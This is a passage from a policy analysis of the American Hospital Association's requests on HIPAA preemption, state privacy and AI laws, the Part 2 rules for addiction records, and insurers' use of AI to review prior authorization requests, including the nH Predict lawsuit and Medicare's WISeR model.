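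Withdrawing the proposal would remove these duties along with the 72-hour provision, and so would making the requirements voluntary, as the AHA requested earlier. The AHA's reasons better support asking HHS to keep the vendor provisions and rewrite the recovery deadline, with a longer schedule for hospitals that can't afford the changes. HHS could do that under its existing powers, but bringing the patient's heart failure app under the same security rules would probably require an act of Congress.

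## State privacy laws and the separate rules for addiction records

The AHA wants to extend HIPAA's duties to more companies, but it also wants Congress to stop states from adding to those duties. It asks Congress to remove most of what remains of 42 CFR Part 2, the federal regulation on addiction treatment records. The AHA says the state laws and Part 2 have made it harder for hospitals to develop and use AI tools.

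### How HIPAA treats state law

HIPAA overrides "contrary" state laws but leaves in place those that are "more stringent" about privacy, so which state laws still apply depends largely on how HHS defines the two terms. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, a state law is contrary if an organization can't obey both it and HIPAA, or if it is an obstacle to HIPAA's purposes.

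A state law can be more stringent than HIPAA by forbidding a disclosure that HIPAA allows, requiring a narrower form of consent, or giving patients greater rights to see and correct their records. HHS gives the example of a state law protecting HIV patients' information, which would prevail over the Privacy Rule in a conflict. If the state law is weaker, HIPAA prevails. In a 2013 case excerpted in vLex's *General rule and exceptions*, a federal appeals court held that HIPAA displaced a Florida statute on releasing deceased nursing home residents' records because the statute gave less protection.

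True conflicts between HIPAA and state law are rare because HIPAA mostly permits disclosures and seldom requires them. If HIPAA allows a hospital to share a record and state law forbids it, the hospital can obey both by not sharing. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* calls a conflict with a stricter state law "unusual."

If Congress only deleted the exception for stricter state laws, many of those laws might still stand because they don't contradict HIPAA. For a "full preemption provision," the AHA would need Congress to state that HIPAA replaces all state law on health privacy.

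### A project that pools records from three states

Suppose a hospital system operates in California, Texas and Washington. It wants to use patient records to check a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate after surgery, and then let the model's developer use the same records to improve its product.

Under HIPAA, checking a clinical AI tool on a health system's own patients generally counts as quality improvement, which doesn't require their permission. But before giving a company identifiable records to improve the company's own product, the health system usually needs each patient's authorization or, if the work is research, a waiver from a review board.

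In California, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act applies in addition to HIPAA. *Navigating State vs. HIPAA Regulations*, a guide from the compliance vendor Accountable, describes the act's controls on consent, use and disclosure as stricter than HIPAA's. The act bars a provider from using medical information for purposes unnecessary to the patient's care, unless the patient agrees or a listed exception applies. The research exception covers clinical investigators, health care research organizations and certain nonprofit institutions, so the system's lawyers would have to decide whether a commercial developer qualifies. Each disclosure of HIV test results generally requires a separate written authorization.

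California also lets patients sue, which HIPAA does not. A patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release of records without proving harm, although courts have required evidence that someone viewed the records. Claims from 100,000 patients could reach $100 million.

Texas's medical privacy statute covers almost anyone who obtains identifiable health information, so it would apply to the developer. It requires those it covers to train their staff. A 2025 Texas law also requires providers to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, which would rule out some cloud storage.

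Washington's My Health My Data Act would not affect the surgical records, because it exempts information that HIPAA protects. But the team would probably need users' consent to train a model on readings from a wellness app that the system offers to the general public.

The system could avoid most of these duties by removing identifying details to HIPAA's standard before the records leave its control. Under California law, any contract to sell or license the data would still have to forbid re-identification. State differences matter most for projects that can't easily use de-identified data. For example, doctors' free-text notes are hard to fully de-identify, and researchers may need identities to match a patient's hospital records with data from elsewhere.

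A cautious legal department might leave out the most restricted records. The developer would then have no evidence of how well the model works for patients with HIV, for example. This is the best version of the AHA's argument about AI, which the AHA reduced to the remark that "data drives algorithm validity" in its October letter to the White House.

### The dispute over a single national standard

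The AHA has long complained about compliance costs and obstacles to sharing records. It asked for stronger preemption in a 2023 letter to Senator Bill Cassidy (AHA, 2023).

Other hospital groups agree. The Federation of American Hospitals, which represents investor-owned hospitals, asked HHS for a single federal framework for health care AI, including a national privacy law that "expressly preempts state laws" (FAH, 2026). The AAMC, the medical colleges' association, listed the "unclear patchwork" of state laws among the barriers to AI adoption.

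These groups represent the organizations that pay for compliance, so their agreement is good evidence that the burden exists, but it doesn't show how large it is. The AHA's October letter did not estimate the cost or name any state law that had stopped an AI project.

HHS adds to the expense by leaving the legal comparison to hospitals. In guidance archived in 2008, the department said it would not decide whether a particular state law was more stringent than the Privacy Rule. Each hospital system that operates across state lines therefore has to pay its own lawyers to answer much the same questions.

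Privacy advocates and state officials make the opposing case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, responded to the same HHS request as the AHA. EPIC (2026) argued that privacy increases patients' trust and improves their health, and that unregulated AI can be used in harmful and unaccountable ways. EPIC has long held that federal privacy law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by California's Rob Bonta, made the same argument to Congress in May 2024 about a general privacy bill.

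States have sometimes acted well before HHS. California has long required providers to supply copies of records within 15 days, while HIPAA allowed 30. HHS did not adopt a 15-day deadline until November 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).

States also regulate companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. According to Accountable's *Which State Laws Are More Stringent Than HIPAA?*, Nevada, like Washington, requires consent for certain uses of consumer health data. These laws will probably matter more as the new federal rule takes effect, because it provides for free transfers of electronic records to patients' health apps. Once a record reaches an app, state law may protect it more than HIPAA does.

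The AHA wrote that varying state laws "only add costs and create complications." They do add costs, but some also benefit patients by letting them get copies of their medical records faster or sue over a leak. Full preemption would take away that right to sue.

Making HIPAA the only health privacy law would also make patients depend heavily on how HHS and the courts read it. In the 2023 letter, the AHA complained that an HHS policy on website tracking tools, such as Google Analytics, violated HIPAA. A federal judge in Texas threw out part of that policy in June 2024, in a suit the AHA had brought. Patients in several states have sued hospitals over similar trackers under state law. With no other health privacy law, a narrower reading of HIPAA would leave those patients with fewer legal options.

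The scope of a preemption law would matter as much as its strength. If Congress displaced state law only for organizations that HIPAA covers, it would simplify hospitals' work and keep Washington State's rules for apps in force. If it displaced state law for all health data without extending HIPAA, neither would cover the heart failure app in the earlier example. The AHA wants both full preemption and HIPAA-like duties for more vendors, but granting only preemption could leave patients less protected than they are now.

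Congress could also write one national rule for using patient records to train and test clinical AI, with security duties for developers and a ban on re-identifying patients. States could keep their rules on access, lawsuits and disclosures to employers or the police. This would address the AHA's complaint about AI without settling the much larger dispute over health privacy, but many other compliance costs would remain.

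### What HHS can change by itself

HHS can't grant the AHA's main request because section 264(c) of HIPAA itself creates the exception for stricter state laws, as HHS commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* explains.

On request, the HHS secretary can exempt a contrary state law from preemption if, for example, the law is necessary to prevent fraud or serves a compelling public health need. But the eCFR text provides no procedure for the secretary to strike down a stricter state privacy law.

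HHS can still narrow the differences by raising the federal minimum. When it shortens the deadline for copies to 15 days, a state's 15-day deadline no longer adds a requirement. HHS could also publish a comparison of state rules on using records for AI, without ruling on which law prevails. The comparison would need no new statute and would spare hospitals some repeated legal work.

### State laws on AI itself

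Health privacy laws regulate information, whatever software a hospital uses, while state AI laws regulate what people do with the software and can apply even if the developer trained it only on de-identified data. Preempting one kind of law would not necessarily affect the other.

California requires hospitals and clinics to put a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI and requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. Several states also restrict insurers' use of algorithms to deny care.

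Some state laws cover both privacy and AI. The Illinois consent rule protects privacy and regulates AI, and the Texas law on where providers store records also contains rules on AI. But HIPAA preemption as the AHA describes it would probably not affect California's notice requirement, since that law concerns what patients know about a message's author. The FAH's request for a single framework for AI in health care would go further than the preemption the AHA describes.

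On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to restrain state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. This order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also called for proposing to Congress a national standard that would override conflicting state laws.

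The order neither singles out health care nor exempts it. It calls for the proposal to Congress to spare state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but does not list health care among them. It also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel companies developing or deploying AI to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Federal lawyers might argue that the California and Texas notices fit that description. They would have to explain why telling a patient about AI differs from the many other disclosures states already require doctors to make to patients.

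The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so six months after the president's warning. On December 7, Horowitz's *States are writing their own playbook* (2026) described states setting different rules on chatbot disclosures, AI note-taking and mental health while federal rules remained unclear. A hospital still has to obey the AI laws of each state where it operates, unless a court blocks a law or Congress overrides it.

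### Why addiction records have their own rules

Congress passed the law behind 42 CFR Part 2 in the early 1970s, more than twenty years before HIPAA. A patient's addiction record can contain evidence of a crime, such as illegal drug use, and the patient can lose a job or custody of a child because of it. According to eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, the regulation is meant to ensure that the existence of a treatment record does not make patients more vulnerable than people who never seek help.

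Part 2 covers federally assisted programs that present themselves as providing addiction diagnosis, treatment or referral. Federal assistance includes taking part in Medicare or having tax-exempt status, so most such programs qualify. In a general hospital, the rules cover an identified addiction unit, but usually not emergency room staff who treat an overdose. Two notes about the same patient's opioid use can therefore have different legal protection if different departments wrote them.

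The older rules made ordinary sharing difficult because a patient generally had to consent to particular disclosures, and the recipient usually could not pass the records on without further consent. Congress used section 3221 of the CARES Act, its March 2020 pandemic relief law, to order HHS to bring Part 2 closer to HIPAA. HHS issued the resulting rule in February 2024 and gave organizations until February 16, 2026, to comply.

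Under the new rule, a patient can sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. HIPAA's category of health care operations includes quality improvement and much administrative work. A hospital or insurer that receives the records under this consent can share them largely as HIPAA permits. The rule also aligned penalties, breach notices and privacy notices with HIPAA, according to the HHS fact sheet.

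The AHA had asked for some of this. When HHS proposed the rule, the AHA supported a single lasting consent but said Congress would have to resolve the conflicts that prevented full alignment with HIPAA. In comments on an earlier proposal, it had acknowledged that the HHS agency then in charge of Part 2 was "statutorily constrained."

Important differences remain:

| Subject | HIPAA | Part 2 since the 2024 rule |
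|---|---|---|
| Sharing for treatment, payment and operations | No patient consent needed | Written consent generally needed, but one consent can cover all future sharing |
| Use in legal proceedings against the patient | Allowed in more circumstances, including under some subpoenas | Specific consent or a court order needed |
| Counselors' separate notes on therapy sessions | Special protection for psychotherapy notes | Similar special protection for addiction counseling notes |
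| Paperwork when sharing records with consent | No comparable notice | A notice of the restrictions, plus the consent or an explanation of its scope |

HHS moved Part 2 further from HIPAA on legal proceedings. Network for Public Health Law's *Summary of 42 CFR Part 2* (2024) notes that the earlier limits applied only to criminal proceedings. The current ones also cover civil, administrative and legislative proceedings against a patient. Another complication, according to the law firm Reed Smith, is that an organization may have to report the same breach to HHS twice.

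### Whether hospitals must keep the records apart

Under the current Part 2 rules, a treatment program, hospital, insurer or business associate that receives addiction records under the single consent "is not required to segregate or segment such records" (eCFR). The AHA's October letter contradicts this, saying that the rules "require separate maintenance" of addiction records. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA and Part 2 Harmonized* explains that the 2024 rule removed earlier language requiring segregation. Hospitals may still separate the records, according to Healio's *What providers should know about changes to substance use confidentiality regulations* (2024).

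The October letter acknowledged "regulatory changes in recent years" but still described separating addiction records as a current requirement. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the February letter objected to "separate handling," a phrase that fits the remaining rules better.

Hospitals still have practical reasons to track these records. If a patient's former spouse sends a subpoena in a custody case, the hospital has to know which entries came from the addiction program, because the limits on legal proceedings apply to those entries wherever they are kept. A label in the electronic record might be enough for that. It is harder when a patient refuses consent. Clinicians outside the program generally can't see that patient's records, so the hospital has to keep some information apart, regardless of the sentence on segregation.

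A patient's refusal to share addiction treatment records can make an AI tool less safe. Methadone, a common treatment for opioid addiction, can cause dangerous heart rhythms when combined with certain other drugs. Software that checks prescriptions for interactions can't warn a cardiologist about methadone if the dose isn't in the data it receives. Part 2 lets a program disclose records without consent in a medical emergency, but that exception doesn't cover routine prescriptions. This example supports the AHA's complaint about incomplete information, though the missing data would affect a clinician reading the chart just as much.

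The AHA's other claim, that Part 2 can limit addiction programs' own use of AI, is weaker. A program doesn't need a patient's consent to give a contractor the information it needs for services such as data processing, if the contractor agrees in writing to follow Part 2. That seems to cover a company whose software drafts counselors' notes, provided it uses the records only for that service. Part 2 also allows scientific research on identifiable records under conditions similar to HIPAA's. Its limits on disclosure apply only to records that would identify a patient, so a developer can train a model on properly de-identified addiction records. The rules do make these projects more complicated.

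### The case for keeping Part 2

HHS began civil enforcement of Part 2 on February 16, 2026, a week before the AHA sent its letter. HHS said civil penalties had never before been available for violations. Its civil rights director, Paula Stannard, said enforcement would give patients confidence and "encourage them to seek [substance use disorder] treatment." HHS gave no figures for how many people avoid treatment because they fear disclosure, so the size of this effect is unclear. The fear is reasonable, since a prosecutor or opposing lawyer could use a treatment record against the patient.

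Patients in custody cases would lose some protection if only HIPAA covered their addiction records. HIPAA lets a hospital answer a lawyer's subpoena if the lawyer has made reasonable efforts to notify the patient or obtain a protective order, whereas Part 2 requires the patient's specific consent or a court order. That difference might reasonably matter to a parent deciding whether to start methadone.

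Medicaid work requirements are also creating new demands for these records. Under a 2025 law, some adults will have to work, study or volunteer to keep their Medicaid coverage, but people with a substance use disorder can qualify for an exemption. A person who claims it may have to give a state agency evidence of the disorder. *Strengthening Critical Protection for Sensitive Substance Use Disorder Information* (Stollings, 2026) reports that HHS published answers to questions about how Part 2 applies to these requirements on September 29, 2026.

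Even without Part 2, hospitals would face different rules in different states. The regulation leaves stricter state laws on addiction records in force, so hospitals would still have to follow those laws unless Congress overrode them too.

HHS could make Part 2 easier to follow without waiting for Congress. After public comment on its proposal, it added the requirement to send a copy or explanation of the consent with each disclosure, and it could probably simplify that requirement through a new rule. It could also accept a single report for a breach that falls under both Part 2 and HIPAA.

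The statute both requires consent and limits the use of addiction records in legal proceedings, and Congress could change one provision without the other. It could let clinicians see these records for treatment without consent, as they can see other records, and keep the ban on using them against the patient. That would meet the AHA's request to remove requirements that "hinder care team access." The AHA also wants full alignment with HIPAA, which would weaken the ban. The October letter gave no reason why a doctor's need to know about methadone should make the record easier to use in court.

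## Insurers' use of AI to approve or deny care

The AHA wants looser data rules for hospitals but firmer rules for health insurers. In its October 2025 letter to the White House, the AHA asked that a clinician independently review every recommendation to deny care in whole or in part, whether or not software produced it. It also asked that the reviewer be trained to judge the patient's condition and the proposed treatment. Insurers could still approve care automatically. In a statement to a Senate committee the same month, the AHA (2025) wrote that using AI to process prior authorizations more quickly "is not inherently problematic."

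### One request, from submission to appeal

A hospital doctor might want to move a 79-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan to a skilled nursing facility for several weeks of therapy after a stroke.

A hospital employee checks whether the plan requires prior authorization, gathers the patient's records and sends them to the insurer. The hospital may use AI to find the relevant notes and draft the request. Hospitals and insurers often still exchange information by old-fashioned means. In comments to CMS on June 15, the AHA (2026) described phone calls, fax machines and a different website for each insurer.

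The health plan's software checks the patient's coverage and compares the request for care with the plan's criteria. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as approving a walker for anyone with a listed diagnosis. Others use machine learning to read the doctor's notes, or to estimate how long the patient will need care based on similar past patients. If the request meets the criteria, the plan can approve it in seconds without involving a person.

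Otherwise the request usually goes to a nurse, who can approve it or pass it to a physician working for the plan. The physician may read the full record, or mostly the software's summary and recommendation. A Medicare Advantage plan now has seven days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one. If it refuses, it must give a specific reason. CMS adopted that requirement in 2024, according to TechTarget.

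The patient or her doctor can appeal a denial, and a different physician at the plan then reviews it. If the plan upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer under contract with Medicare, and further appeals can reach a judge. But a stroke patient can't wait months for therapy, so her family may pay for the facility themselves or take her home.

After a plan approves two weeks of care, it may also use software that forecasts the patient's recovery to decide when to stop paying. It normally has to give the patient two days' notice, and the patient can ask an outside quality organization for a fast review.

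An algorithm can influence an insurer's decision even if a doctor signs every denial. It affects which requests a person examines and which facts that person reads first. It can also produce an expected discharge date that the patient's doctors have to argue against.

### What Medicare Advantage rules require

CMS issued the main rules in April 2023 and applied them to coverage from January 2024. Under 42 CFR 422.101, a plan must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those criteria settle the question. It must also base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Under 42 CFR 422.566, if a plan expects to deny a request on medical grounds, a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the denial before the plan issues it.

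Neither provision mentions AI, but CMS explained how they apply to algorithms in February 2024 guidance to plans. Plans may use software to help with a decision, but they may not rely on a large data set instead of the individual patient's circumstances. One of the agency's examples closely resembles the stroke patient's case. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

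The AHA said in its October letter that the regulations specify that AI cannot "act alone" and make plans responsible for a tool's accuracy and freedom from bias. Most of this comes from the guidance, not the regulations, and CMS can revise the guidance without a new rulemaking. CMS proposed in late 2024 to write AI safeguards into the regulations but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

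The law already requires Medicare Advantage plans to have a qualified clinician review every medical denial, which is most of what the AHA wants from them. The AHA also wants that review to be independent. The current regulation doesn't specify how much of the record the reviewer must read, or whether the reviewer may see the software's recommendation beforehand.

The AHA also wants CMS to police these plans more closely. In a March 2026 letter about fraud and waste, the AHA (2026) listed "complex prior authorization requirements and opaque coverage rules" among the practices that deserve more scrutiny.

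### Insurers outside those rules

Outside Medicare Advantage, a patient's protection depends on who pays for the coverage.

| Type of coverage | Who must review a denial on medical grounds | Do state laws on insurers' AI apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A clinician with relevant expertise, before the denial | Generally no, because federal law displaces them |
| Medicaid managed care | Someone with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs | Depends on the state |
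| Insurance that an individual or employer buys from an insurer | Depends largely on state law | Yes |
| Self-funded employer plan | Federal rules require the plan to consult a health professional only on appeal | Generally no |

In a self-funded plan, the employer pays the medical bills and usually hires an insurer to administer them. More than 60 percent of American workers with job-based coverage are in such plans. A 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, generally prevents states from regulating these plans as insurance. Under the law's rules, any professional the plan consults on an appeal must have had no part in the first decision, but a worker who doesn't appeal may never get that review.

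Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* notes that CMS's 2024 rule on prior authorization omits employer plans and plans sold on state-run insurance exchanges. LaPointe (2026), in *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*, reported that Amazon, Google and Meta were among the employers that agreed in October to change their self-funded plans' policies.

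California has one of the most detailed state laws. Its SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review medical necessity. The software must take the patient's individual circumstances into account and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review how well it performs.

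Other states have written narrower bans. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* reports that Washington forbids insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for denying prior authorization and requires a licensed practitioner to decide. It describes the laws in Texas, Arizona and Maryland as parallel. An insurer can nominally comply with a sole-basis ban by adding a human signature to the software's recommendation. California's inspection power gives regulators a better chance of finding out whether the person who signed reviewed the case. All these laws would be at risk if Congress overrode state AI rules.

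### What the evidence shows about AI and denials

The AHA's October letter cited three pieces of evidence. They reasonably support the claim that insurers deny too much care, but they are much less useful for judging how far AI is responsible.

The first is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and examined how they handled requests for post-acute care. Patients like the stroke patient need this care after leaving a hospital. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review.

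Humana's denial rate for post-acute care was more than 16 times its overall denial rate. Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, links this figure to insurers' introduction of AI review tools. But the figure compares different kinds of care, and post-acute stays are expensive, so an insurer has reason to examine them closely with or without AI. The UnitedHealthcare trend suggests a link to AI more strongly because it follows one kind of care over time. However, insurers relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic, so the 2020 rate may have been unusually low, which could also explain the trend.

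The report's most direct evidence on automation is the minutes of a 2021 UnitedHealthcare meeting. Tests of an automated model had produced faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the additional denials occurred because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. Nobody can tell from the denial rate whether the model was catching human errors or refusing care that patients needed, and the staff did not have independent doctors re-review the cases.

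The AHA's second source is an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,000 practicing physicians, conducted online in December 2024. The AHA wrote that 62 percent of doctors think insurers' use of AI is increasing denials of necessary care. The AMA's own announcement gave the figure as 61 percent and described those doctors as "concerned" that this was happening. Doctors see the denials their patients receive but usually can't see whether an algorithm was involved, so the survey measures their suspicions.

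Doctors can report more reliably on the overall burden of prior authorization. The AHA's June comments cited AMA findings that physicians and their staff complete about 40 requests per physician each week and spend nearly two working days on them. About one in four physicians said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* adds that a third of physicians in the latest survey said insurers often or always deny their requests. These are self-reports from people who dislike the process, though they at least know firsthand how much paperwork it involves.

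The AHA's third figure is that insurers eventually pay 70 percent of the claims they initially deny. This probably comes from a survey of hospitals by Premier, a company that sells them purchasing and data services, which published a matching result in 2025. Premier estimated that hospitals spent $25.7 billion in 2023 on disputes with insurers over claims, including about $18 billion on claims that insurers ended up paying.

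A claim is a bill for care that the patient has usually already received, so the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often insurers wrongly block treatment. Insurers also deny claims because of missing documents or wrong billing codes, and pay once the hospital corrects the problem. The AHA called the administrative cost of such claims "a complete waste." Much of it probably is, but some of the waste comes from hospitals' mistakes. The 70 percent figure also doesn't separate denials by software from denials by people.

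The research group KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, or 6.4 percent of the total. Patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12 percent of those denials, and the plans reversed more than 80 percent of the ones appealed. People probably appeal the denials they think they can overturn, so a smaller share of the rest may be mistakes.

The HHS inspector general avoided that problem by drawing a random sample. For a 2022 report, it reviewed 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week of June 2019, and found that 13 percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, plans would have wrongly denied about 400,000 requests in 2023. The sample is a useful baseline because it predates much of the recent AI. Repeating the study and recording which denials involved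 an algorithm would show more about AI's effect than any of the AHA's three sources.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

A lawsuit in Minnesota may produce some of the missing evidence. In November 2023, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. They allege that the company used the estimates to override doctors and cut off payment, and that the program has a 90 percent error rate. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions and that its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria.

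The 90 percent figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs themselves say that only a tiny fraction of members appeal, so the figure can't serve as an error rate for all denials.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide, without reinterpreting Medicare's rules, whether the company kept that promise. The ruling allowed the case to move into discovery, where each side has to hand over evidence. Tunheim did not decide whether the algorithm had caused wrongful denials.

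### Whether a clinician's signature is a real check

Insurers already have doctors sign many denials, and some of those doctors have spent very little time on each one. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported on a Cigna system that compared claims with a list of approved diagnoses for certain tests and treatments. When a claim didn't match the list, the system sent it to company doctors, who could deny such claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

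Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, which it applied to bills for inexpensive services after patients had received them. The example therefore doesn't show how insurers review requests for nursing home stays, but it does show that a doctor can be involved in a decision without reading the patient's file.

Management can also discourage employees from disagreeing with software. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told employees to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1 percent of the days its algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. An employee who recommended another week for a stroke patient would have missed the target.

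Reviewers may defer to software even without such pressure. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. Wrong suggestions therefore misled even specialists doing their usual work, though insurance reviewers read files rather than images, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

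The AHA wants "independent" review but doesn't define the term. Insurers could fairly easily make review independent of the software. The reviewer could read the request and the patient's record and write down a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation. The insurer could mix in test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to find out how often reviewers catch them. It could also log how long each review takes and how often the reviewer overrules the software. An override rate near zero on difficult cases would be a warning sign that reviewers may be deferring to the software.

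Independence from the insurer is harder to achieve, because the reviewer works for the company that saves money when it denies care. At a minimum, insurers could stop setting targets for how often reviewers agree with an algorithm. CMS could also have outside clinicians re-examine a random sample of each plan's denials, as the inspector general did, and publish the results.

The workload looks manageable. If physicians spent ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million denials of 2023, the total would be about 530,000 hours, the work of roughly 270 full-time doctors across all Medicare Advantage plans. The actual total would be higher because reviewers would also have to read the requests they ended up approving. Some insurers presumably spend this much time on difficult cases already.

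A patient who loses necessary care needs a human reviewer who can explain the decision and correct it, even though the reviewer won't always be more accurate than the software. A tired doctor may miss something in a 300-page record that a program finds, so there is good reason to let the reviewer consult the software after making a first judgment.

### WISeR and prior authorization in traditional Medicare

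Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has mostly paid for care without requiring approval first. In a test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, CMS now hires technology companies to review requests to approve selected services, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the test began on January 1, 2026, in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031.

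CMS is trying this to reduce waste. In its request for applicants, it estimated that waste, including fraud and services of little value to patients, accounts for 25 percent of US health spending. An unnecessary implant also exposes the patient to surgery for no benefit.

WISeR requires a human clinician to decide whether to deny care. It therefore formally meets the AHA's main demand, but the AHA still objected and urged CMS to delay the start by at least six months. Hospitals would have to set up a new approval process for patients who had never needed one. The House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment to block the program's funding, but Kaizen Automation reports that it was dropped in the final budget negotiations.

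Critics have also objected to how CMS pays the companies, which each receive a percentage of the savings from lower spending. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS sees no incentive for the companies to deny requests improperly, because the agency will monitor denials and can cut a company's payment or remove it from the program. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained program records showing that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. If payment rises in proportion to savings, a company that lost 10 percent for poor quality could make up the loss by increasing measured savings by about 11 percent. CMS would then have to rely mainly on the threat of removal to deter improper denials.

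The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Sen. Cantwell's office, found from data from 16 Washington hospitals that patients were waiting longer for care.

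A high denial rate doesn't prove the denials were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and doctors new to the process may send incomplete requests that they later correct. The hospital data come from the state's hospital association, which has an interest in the outcome. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter asking CMS for figures that would help show whether the denials were justified, including decision times, the number of approvals and denials, and appeal rates for each state. An outside medical review of some denied requests would help even more.

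Congress might end Medicare's WISeR experiment. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that a determination by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, opened the way to a possible repeal. CMS has changed the program's scope only slightly. It postponed two of the planned services, but KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, a study of Medicare claims from 2019 to 2025, found that these accounted for less than 1 percent of spending on the services involved.

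### The June 2026 comments and the rule's outcome

In April 2026, CMS proposed to extend its 2024 prior authorization rule to drugs. In its June comments, the AHA generally supported the proposal but also wanted insurers to decide standard requests within 72 hours and urgent ones within 24 hours, for all drugs and services. The existing limits for services are seven days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

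The AHA also wanted better data on prior authorization. Insurers covered by the 2024 rule had to start publishing figures on their decisions by March 31, 2026. The AHA complained that many had combined the results for all services, so nobody could see which kinds of care they were refusing, and that some had put the figures on obscure web pages. It asked CMS to require results for each service and to post every insurer's report in one place. This is one of the AHA's best requests, because an average that includes thousands of routine scans would hide a jump in denials of nursing home care.

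The letter's eight main recommendations don't mention AI or clinician review. The AHA could have asked CMS to make insurers report how many denials began with an algorithm's recommendation and how often reviewers overruled it. Without those numbers, even data on each service could show that denials had risen but not that AI was the cause.

Shorter deadlines could also make reviews less careful. An insurer with 24 hours to decide has more reason to rely on software and to hurry the doctor who checks its output. Automatically approving straightforward requests would leave doctors more time for the rest. CMS could require insurers to show that they have enough reviewers to meet the deadline.

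The AHA prefers voluntary cybersecurity practices for hospitals, but it told CMS that it finds "voluntary approaches to be insufficient" for testing insurers' electronic systems. It wants mandatory tests, public results and a certification program. It argues that a system can meet the technical standard and still leave a request pending indefinitely, so hospital staff have to go back to using the telephone. That is plausible, but a similar argument would support requiring hospitals to test whether they can restore their systems after an attack.

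CMS has adopted only part of the proposal. WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* reports that a hospital payment rule, published on August 4 and effective October 1, finalized updated technical standards for exchanging data. WEDI, an industry group that works on electronic health data, still describes the drug requirements and shorter decision times as proposals.

Insurers also have trouble meeting requirements CMS has already adopted. The 2024 rule gives them until January 1, 2027, to set up systems for receiving and answering prior authorization requests electronically. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported in November that only one in ten insurers in a WEDI survey said they were completely ready. Hospitals that expect to stop faxing requests in January may have to continue.

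### The insurers' defense

Insurers argue that AI helps patients by speeding up approvals. Some Medicare Advantage plans say the tools support clinical decisions and reduce paperwork, according to Georgetown CHIR. The AHA accepts part of this argument. In its June comments, it acknowledged that prior authorization has a role in deciding what insurance should cover, and it didn't object to automatic approvals in its October letter.

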